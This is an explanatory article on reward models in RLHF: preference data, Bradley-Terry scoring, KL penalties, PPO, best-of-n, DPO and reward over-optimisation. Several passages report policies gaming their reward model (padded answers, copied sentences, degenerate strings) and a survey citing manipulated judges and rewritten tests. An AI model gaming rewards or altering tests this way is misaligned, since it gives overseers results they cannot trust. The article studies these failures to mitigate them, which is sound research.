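# Reward modelling in the Gemini era: how it works, how it fails and how frontier language models are trained with it

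## What is a reward model, and how does it steer a language model?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons between answers. They then train a language model, the kind of system behind Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score higher. The system being trained is usually called the policy, which here is the language model.

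RLHF comes late in training a language model. Pretraining comes first and teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model to imitate answers that people wrote. This helps a lot, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a harmless synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate bad human answers as well as good ones.

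### Why anyone needs a learned score

Reinforcement learning avoids this, provided somebody can supply the score. A video game has a built-in score, but nobody has a formula for what makes a summary good or a reply helpful, and the existing approximations perform badly. ROUGE, long a standard automatic measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with human choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE matched the labellers' choice about 57 percent of the time for summaries from an ordinary fine-tuned model, and about 50 percent, no better than chance, for summaries from the better model that the team had trained on human feedback.

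Training a language model this way takes more scores than people can practically provide. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote two million texts in a training run, and each needed a score. The team collected between a few thousand and 60,000 human judgements per task. A reward model can learn from those judgements and then score all the texts.

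The modern form of the idea comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper that did not involve language. They wanted to train systems on goals that a person can recognise but can't demonstrate or write down. In their best-known example, a person taught a simulated one-legged robot to backflip by watching pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picking the better one. After 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the move. Across their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the system did.

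Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text two years later, and Stiennon and colleagues then made it work well on one task, summarising posts from the forum site Reddit. People preferred the summaries from their policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original human ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. In 2024 *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reported a close reproduction of that work on a family of open models.

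The step to general-purpose assistants came with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They had about 40 contractors write and compare answers to prompts that customers had sent. Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though the training used only a few tens of thousands of labelled prompts. The pipeline is still the textbook version, in which developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, fit a reward model to comparisons, and train the policy against the reward model.

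### Preference data, and how far people agree

The basic unit of the data is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is a reason to use comparisons even though a mark out of ten looks more informative. Ziegler and colleagues tried marks from 1 to 10 in an early version and ran into several problems. Two careful labellers would use the scale differently. Marks bunched around 7 and 8, so someone clicking almost at random could pass the quality checks. Marks also drifted over the course of training, because labellers adjusted to what the improving policy was writing.

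Comparisons have their own cost, which is that each one carries very little information. A choice between two options is worth at most one bit, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a 2018 follow-up to the robot work, put the yield at a few hundred bits per person per hour. Ouyang and colleagues stretched their labellers' time by showing between four and nine answers at once and asking for a ranking. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, for a single reading of the prompt. (Those pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step.)

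It also matters which answers people compare, because a reward model is most reliable on text similar to what it has seen, and the policy's outputs change during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score, which produced endless rallies. They fixed this by collecting comparisons throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues did the same with text, but found that it made debugging and quality control very difficult. They recommended working in batches: gather comparisons, fit the reward model, train the policy, then gather more comparisons from the new policy. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this method.

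The labels measure what labellers do, which may differ from what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues asked for accurate summaries, but their policy learned to copy whole sentences, 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones by large margins, so in the narrow sense the training had worked. The researchers' explanation is that copying is easy to check, so a labeller in a hurry can use it as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

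Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising the labelling far more closely, with paid training, a shared chat room, and a rule that labellers write down what they take a summary to mean before they see the original post. Agreement between judges is the usual check on such efforts:

| Study and task | Judges | Agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four summaries | two labellers | 46% | 25% |
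| | two authors | 61% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | two labellers | 72% | 50% |
| | two researchers | 73% | 50% |
| | labeller and researcher | 77% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, answers to varied prompts | two labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% | 50% |
| | two labellers who did not | 77.3% | 50% |

Two trained people reading the same two answers disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs. Some of this is carelessness, but probably not most of it, since the researchers who wrote the instructions disagreed with each other about as often. Agreement depends heavily on difficulty. In the summarisation data, it ranged from about 65 percent when both summaries came from the same policy to about 85 percent for the best labellers on easy pairs. Researchers who discussed a case first reached about 95 percent. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised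 agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the team still mostly collected one label per pair because it preferred more pairs to cleaner labels.

Disagreement among labellers limits any reward model's accuracy. If labellers draw independently on the same pool of opinion and agree 72.6 percent of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single label at most 84 percent of the time. It would reach that figure if disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, but only 73 percent if the disagreement were confined to pairs on which opinion is evenly split. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested matched 72.4 percent of choices by labellers whose data had gone into training and 69.6 percent of choices by other labellers. Much of the shortfall from 100 percent therefore comes from disagreement among labellers, so accuracy in the low seventies is better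 than it sounds.

### From comparisons to scores

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, because judging text requires much of the same knowledge as writing it. The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into one number for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). Developers replace that layer with a small one, with random starting weights, that produces a single number, the score r. The score is meaningless until the model is trained on preference pairs.

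The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It states that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues note: the gap between two players' Elo points is an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

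The training loss for a pair of answers is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 0.73, so the model assigns a 73 percent probability to a person preferring A. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss, which widens the gap a little if the person chose A and narrows it more strongly if the person chose B.

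Each label pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap, which is the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. At a gap of 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.73, so a label for A pushes the gap up with strength 0.27 and a label for B pushes it down with strength 0.73. If people choose A 73 percent of the time, the two pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The fitted gap therefore measures how lopsided opinion is. It is the log-odds of the choice, so a pair on which opinion splits 88 to 12 ends up with a gap of about 2.

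When raters all prefer the same response in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this problem by assuming that raters choose at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

Only differences between scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero lies. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so the data can't fix a common zero across prompts either. If a poem scores 5 and an answer to a tax question scores 3, that doesn't mean the poem is the better response to its prompt. Developers choose a zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged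 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations.

The model also assumes that every answer to a prompt can be ranked on a single scale, so it can't represent a loop in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Differences in score must also add up. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 88 percent of the time, even if people's actual choices differ. The model also pools all labellers' preferences. If half want brevity and half want detail, a short answer and a detailed one get equal scores, even though no labeller considers them equal. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

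### The training objective and its best solution

Training the policy only to maximise the reward model's score goes badly. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this on a task that rewarded cheerful continuations of a story, the policy wrote strings like "easily easily easily". The reward model had never seen such text, and its scores for it were worthless. Past some point, quality falls as the score rises. This is called over-optimisation, the subject of the next section.

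The standard safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of where it started, the reference model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is computed by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence, measured in nats, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Stiennon and colleagues, who set β to 0.05, include the term because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one stock answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

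An accident at OpenAI showed the separate effects of the two halves of this formula, with the reward determining what the text was about and the KL penalty keeping it readable. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone should have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while optimising for whatever labellers disliked most. The instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit text low ratings. The run continued overnight while the team slept, and by morning the model was producing only sexually explicit text, fluently, from any opening.

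The objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, start from the reference model, multiply each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale.

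To prove this, let q be this distribution. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ q) for any policy. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals q, so q maximizes the objective.

Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers:

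| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Strong | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the factors are e^0, e^1 and e^2, or 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79, and dividing by that sum gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the factors, which raises the strong answer's probability to four fifths. Adding 100 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged because the common factor cancels in the division, so it doesn't matter here that the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary.

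The optimum still gives the weak answer 18 percent of the time because moving further from the reference model would add more penalty than reward. A policy that always gave the strong answer would get a reward of 2, but it would be 1.61 nats from the reference model, leaving 2 − 1.61 = 0.39. Keeping the reference model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. The optimum has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03. A developer who finds that policy too close to the reference model can lower β, but doing so places more trust in the reward model.

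You can compute this on paper for three answers, but it's infeasible for real text because Z is a sum over every possible answer. The summaries in the Reddit experiments were at most 48 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10^225 strings of that length. The methods in use differ mainly in how they avoid computing Z.

### Policy-gradient training

The oldest approach is to move the policy towards the optimum gradually, one batch of samples at a time. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is the simplest version. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training subtracts the KL penalty for that answer, β log(π/π₀), to give a net reward R. Training then adjusts the policy's weights in proportion to (R − b) times the gradient of log π(y), where b is a baseline, roughly the policy's average net reward, and the gradient is the direction in which the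 answer's probability rises fastest. This makes answers with a net reward above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. The method doesn't require knowing Z or having an example of a better answer.

A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. One variant draws several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. In the three-answer example, the KL penalty is zero at the start of training because the policy and reference model are identical. If four draws at that point give weak, weak, middling and strong answers, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2, the baseline for the strong answer is 0.33, so its update is weighted by 2 − 0.33 = +1.67. The weight is +0.33 for the middling answer and −1 for each weak one.

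As the strong answer becomes more probable, its KL penalty grows and reduces its advantage, while the weak answer gets a KL bonus because it has become less probable than it was. At the optimum, these adjustments make the net rewards equal. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and all three answers have a net reward of 1.03. No answer beats the average, so training stops changing the probabilities on average.

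This theory assumes that the policy can represent the optimum and trains for long enough. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close a small model gets to the optimum in practice, using an artificial reward for which they could estimate the optimum by sampling. After two million samples, the budget of their main experiments, a significant gap remained. Longer training closed most of it.

Most early RLHF work used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which treats each token as a separate decision. The reward model scores only the finished answer, so PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate how well a partial answer will turn out. PPO then credits each token with the change it made to that estimate. It also clips its updates, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction since the last batch of samples was drawn, moving it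 further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Clipping restrains the size of each step from a recent version of the policy, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model.

PPO can require four large networks in memory at once (policy, reference model, critic and reward model), and it is sensitive to its settings. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that language models don't need most of this machinery. PPO was developed in settings where the policy starts out random and one bad step can wreck it, but a pretrained model starts out competent and puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens. In the paper's runs, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. The simplest policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win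 rate across the datasets and models tested, and a variant that samples several responses per prompt did better still. The models dated from 2023 and had around seven billion parameters or fewer, so the margins may not hold for newer or larger models, but the argument about starting points doesn't depend on size. Researchers have continued to develop variants, and the bibliography of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes several from 2025 alone.

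### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can be used without training the policy. The system draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. This amounts to a different and better policy, though every answer still comes from the reference model.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, Google, 2024) gives the exact probabilities. The chance that best-of-n returns a particular answer is the chance that all n draws score no higher than it, minus the chance that all n score lower. In the three-answer example with n = 4, best-of-n returns the weak answer only if all four draws are weak, which has probability 0.5^4 ≈ 0.06. The middling answer has probability 0.8^4 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.35, and the strong one has the remaining 0.59. This policy earns an average reward of 1.53 at a distance of 0.56 nats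 from the reference model. The optimal policy at the same distance would earn about 1.55, only slightly more.

The distance grows slowly with n. Researchers had long calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound (0.64 in the example, against a true value of 0.56). The bound is close when the reference model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, as with long texts, and can be far off when only a few answers are possible. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single draw from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the single draw has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of all n + 1 draws.

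By that formula, even choosing the best of 1,000 answers stays within 6 nats of the original model. Best-of-n is therefore hard to push into producing absurd answers, but it is also weak if a developer wants a large change. Ziegler and colleagues let their cheerful-continuation policy reach 10 nats, and best-of-n would need some 60,000 draws per answer to match that. The method also has to generate the extra answers for every query. A common compromise, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models, is to generate the best-of-n answers once and fine-tune the policy on them.

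Best-of-n also depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every reward does not change which answers it picks. The same doubling has the same effect on the KL-regularised optimum as halving β.

### Direct preference optimisation

Policy-gradient training takes a reward model and looks for the policy that is optimal for it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the formula for the optimum also runs the other way. Given a policy, one can ask for which reward it would be optimal, and the answer is the rearranged equation from the proof above:

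r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The intractable Z is still there, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. So it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and no reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ),

with w the preferred answer and l the other one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss from before, with β log(π/π₀) in the place of the score.

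In the example, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives log(π/π₀) values of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 for the three answers. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by 1.03. Someone who had only the two sets of probabilities could therefore recover the rewards up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy.

In practice, direct preference optimisation (DPO) is ordinary supervised training. It starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit score is zero and every pair has a predicted probability of 0.5. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the implicit scores rank wrongly get the most weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Training requires no sampling, no critic and no separate reward model in memory. The DPO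 paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" because log(π/π₀) can still score any answer.

It is less clear whether DPO matches the longer route in quality. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with PPO on Reddit summaries, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58 percent of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker because the PPO model they could obtain did no better than the base model. They used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did as well or better. A year later, Ahmadian and colleagues found that their simple policy-gradient method outperformed DPO on every dataset and model they tried.

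These results don't necessarily conflict, since a badly tuned PPO is easy to beat. The older approach also has a structural advantage where there are enough resources to use it. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't use what the policy writes during training. A separate reward model can score those new answers, which makes it useful but also exposes it to text unlike anything in its training data.

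### Other sources of reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, is the same kind of training, but an AI model supplies the labels instead of people, often following instructions that people wrote. The score can also come from a program instead of a learned judge. This is called a verifiable reward, and the program computes it by checking, for example, whether a final answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Current frontier models are trained with verifiable rewards too.

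## What happens when a model is optimised too hard against its reward model?

Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Answers usually improve at first, then level off and get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. The decline is easy to miss because developers can monitor the score more readily than the quality of the answers.

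### Why a high score attracts errors

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's real quality plus some error, so picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for errors that inflate the score. Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top scorer among 100 answers then scores about 3.5 on average, and half of that is error. Its real quality is about 1.8, while the best of the 100 answers has a quality of about 2.5. In general, quality's share of the top score is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.

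Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient, but it can't explain a decline in quality. In the example, each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality, however hard one selects. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the score rises.

Training tends to make a reward model's errors worse, because the reward model learned from answers that an earlier policy wrote. For example, longer answers in that data may usually have been better, because informative answers tend to be long, and the reward model may have learned to reward length. The policy then scores well by writing longer answers. Soon it writes padded answers longer than any in the data, and the reward model still rewards the length. Each update changes the policy that writes the next batch of samples, so training keeps moving towards whatever the reward model overrates, and no comparison in the data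 corrects it.

### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge quality throughout many runs would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and treated its score as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

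Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that gold reward followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets the early gain per unit of distance and b sets how quickly errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The team found the curves by trying different shapes, so the curves might have fitted only the data at hand. To check, they settled on the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed that it held at 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it is probably wrong at very small distances.

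For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve peaks where a − 2bd = 0, which is at d = 2, or a KL of 4 nats. The KL for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it reaches 4 nats at about n = 148.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
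| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

At d = 4 the gain is gone, and the chosen answer is no better than a single random draw. Reaching that point takes 24 million draws, though, which nobody is likely to make. Six draws already give about three quarters of the best possible gain, and the top of the curve is broad, so with these coefficients a developer would have to draw a very large number of answers to do real harm.

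Reinforcement learning is easier to overdo. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at a KL of 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55. Without a KL penalty, KL in the PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run can pass the peak if it isn't stopped in time. PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, which makes KL a poor way to compare the two. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher gold peak.

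Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* hardly changed with the proxy's size while *b* fell smoothly, so the team could predict the peak gold score for a given size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data gave no better gold score than one pass, but a single pass over four times as much data improved the score considerably.

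Policy size seemed to have little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

The gold model was a reward model from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies. If both overrate a confident tone, the experiment counts that shared error as quality. Unlike human labels, the gold labels had no noise. People can also prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, and the set-up rules out this gap between labels and intentions. These omissions mostly suggest that over-optimisation against human labels is worse than the curves show.

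Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists manipulated judges and rewritten tests among the exploits in newer systems.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different answers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

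The argument sets two limits on the average gain in gold reward. The first comes from a standard inequality in information theory, which says that the gain at a KL of K is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Gold reward can therefore grow no faster than the square root of KL, which explains why d was the natural unit for the early part of the 2022 curves. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Since the gain can't exceed either limit, optimising to a KL much beyond log M can only exploit errors. (The full result also includes a factor for how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.) On this account, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra optimisation.

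To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, and a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent. Those results barely distinguish the two, but √log M fitted the larger proxies better. Curves proportional to M or to its square root fitted far worse. The pattern held when the team added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

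Either way, more data brings sharply diminishing returns. If the peak were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy. PPO uses much more KL for the same improvement, so a developer couldn't directly use log M as the KL budget for a PPO run.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

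That derivation relies on normally distributed rewards, for which extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed rewards, for which they are less rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

Suppose the chance that an answer from the reference model has a reward above x is 1/x², for x of 1 or more. Then one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in 2,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, adds about 10 to the average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.005 nats, because its behaviour is unchanged 99.95 percent of the time. If the threshold is a million instead, and the policy gives answers above it one time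 in 200,000, the average still rises by about 10, but the divergence falls to 0.00007 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), giving answers above 10,000 one time in 2,000 adds about 5 to the average reward and produces a divergence of about 5 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero. If the proxy reward is the sum of a light-tailed true utility and a heavy-tailed error, those policies have enormous proxy rewards but are no more useful than the reference model. The proof covers language models because the reward depends only on the finished text.

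The result shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both grow large. Bounding the reward also prevents the problem, although clipping causes other problems where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading.

By contrast, they also prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises true utility without limit. This result can fail without independence. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. The errors average out to zero at every level of quality, but selecting for extremely high scores still returns mostly middling answers with huge errors, and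 average quality goes back to where it started.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result when they fed random tokens to the larger one. They also searched directly for text that the larger model overrates. If a policy produced their best example 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence from the original model would be 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The catastrophe therefore looks unlikely for reward models like these, though a stronger search might find worse examples. For the same reason, heavy tails probably don't explain the 2022 curves, which are more likely to come from errors that depend on quality, as with the padded answers.

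### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it trains no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, that apply different losses to the same log-ratios. They varied β to reach different KL distances. In place of gold reward, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

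Win rates rose with KL and then fell under all three methods. With a loose KL constraint, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. Penalising length didn't eliminate the decline. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 and a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, both fitted these win rates well, so the data don't show which is right.

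This happens because the DPO loss doesn't change when the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability by the same factor. The lost probability then has to go to other answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor minimises the loss, whether it splits all the probability between them or gives nearly all of it to C, which appears in no comparison. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

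The usual training statistics did not predict over-optimisation either. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between a policy's win rate and how accurately its implicit scores ranked preference pairs.

### Stronger penalties and earlier stopping

Developers can try to limit over-optimisation by raising β, the weight on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tested a range of KL penalties on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a proxy reward model of the same size. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, but the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, with runs ending sooner on the same curve of gold score against KL. The team warned that this result might be sensitive to PPO's settings. If it holds more widely, developers can use β to choose a point on the curve but not to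 raise its peak.

Stopping early has the same limitation, and it also requires knowing when to stop. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried it on Qwen3-8B, an open model learning to write short stories, and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, learning to plan alignment experiments. Each model was trained against a proxy, which was the same model prompted to grade answers, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. They checked the policy against the expert every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the expert's score fell. For Qwen, this recovered 8 percent of the gain available from training directly on the expert's scores, and for Haiku it recovered 39 percent. The turning point varied a lot between runs, and they found it hard to reverse over-optimisation once it had happened. Early stopping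 can prevent the decline, but if the reward model is weak, the policy may not have improved much by the best stopping point.

### Updates that allow for error

Other remedies keep the same reward model but trust it less. (Using several reward models, by ensembles or weight averaging, is the subject of the next section.) In a policy-gradient update, the worst mistakes are the ones that put an answer on the wrong side of the baseline, because they reverse the direction of the update. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate how easily that could happen. The reward model turns each answer into a list of features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them. Their method finds the smallest change in those weights that would move the answer across the baseline:

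radius = |reward − baseline| / distance of the answer's features from the group average.

It then multiplies the answer's update by 1 − ε/radius, where ε sets the level of distrust. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above the baseline, but one has features at a distance of 10 from the average and the other at 40. Their radii are 0.05 and 0.0125. With ε = 0.02, the first keeps 60 percent of its update. The second gets a multiplier of −0.6, so training makes it less likely despite its good score. In tests with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, this method had a higher win rate than ensembles and other baselines in most settings, as judged by a gold reward model. It needs only one reward model and none of that model's training data.

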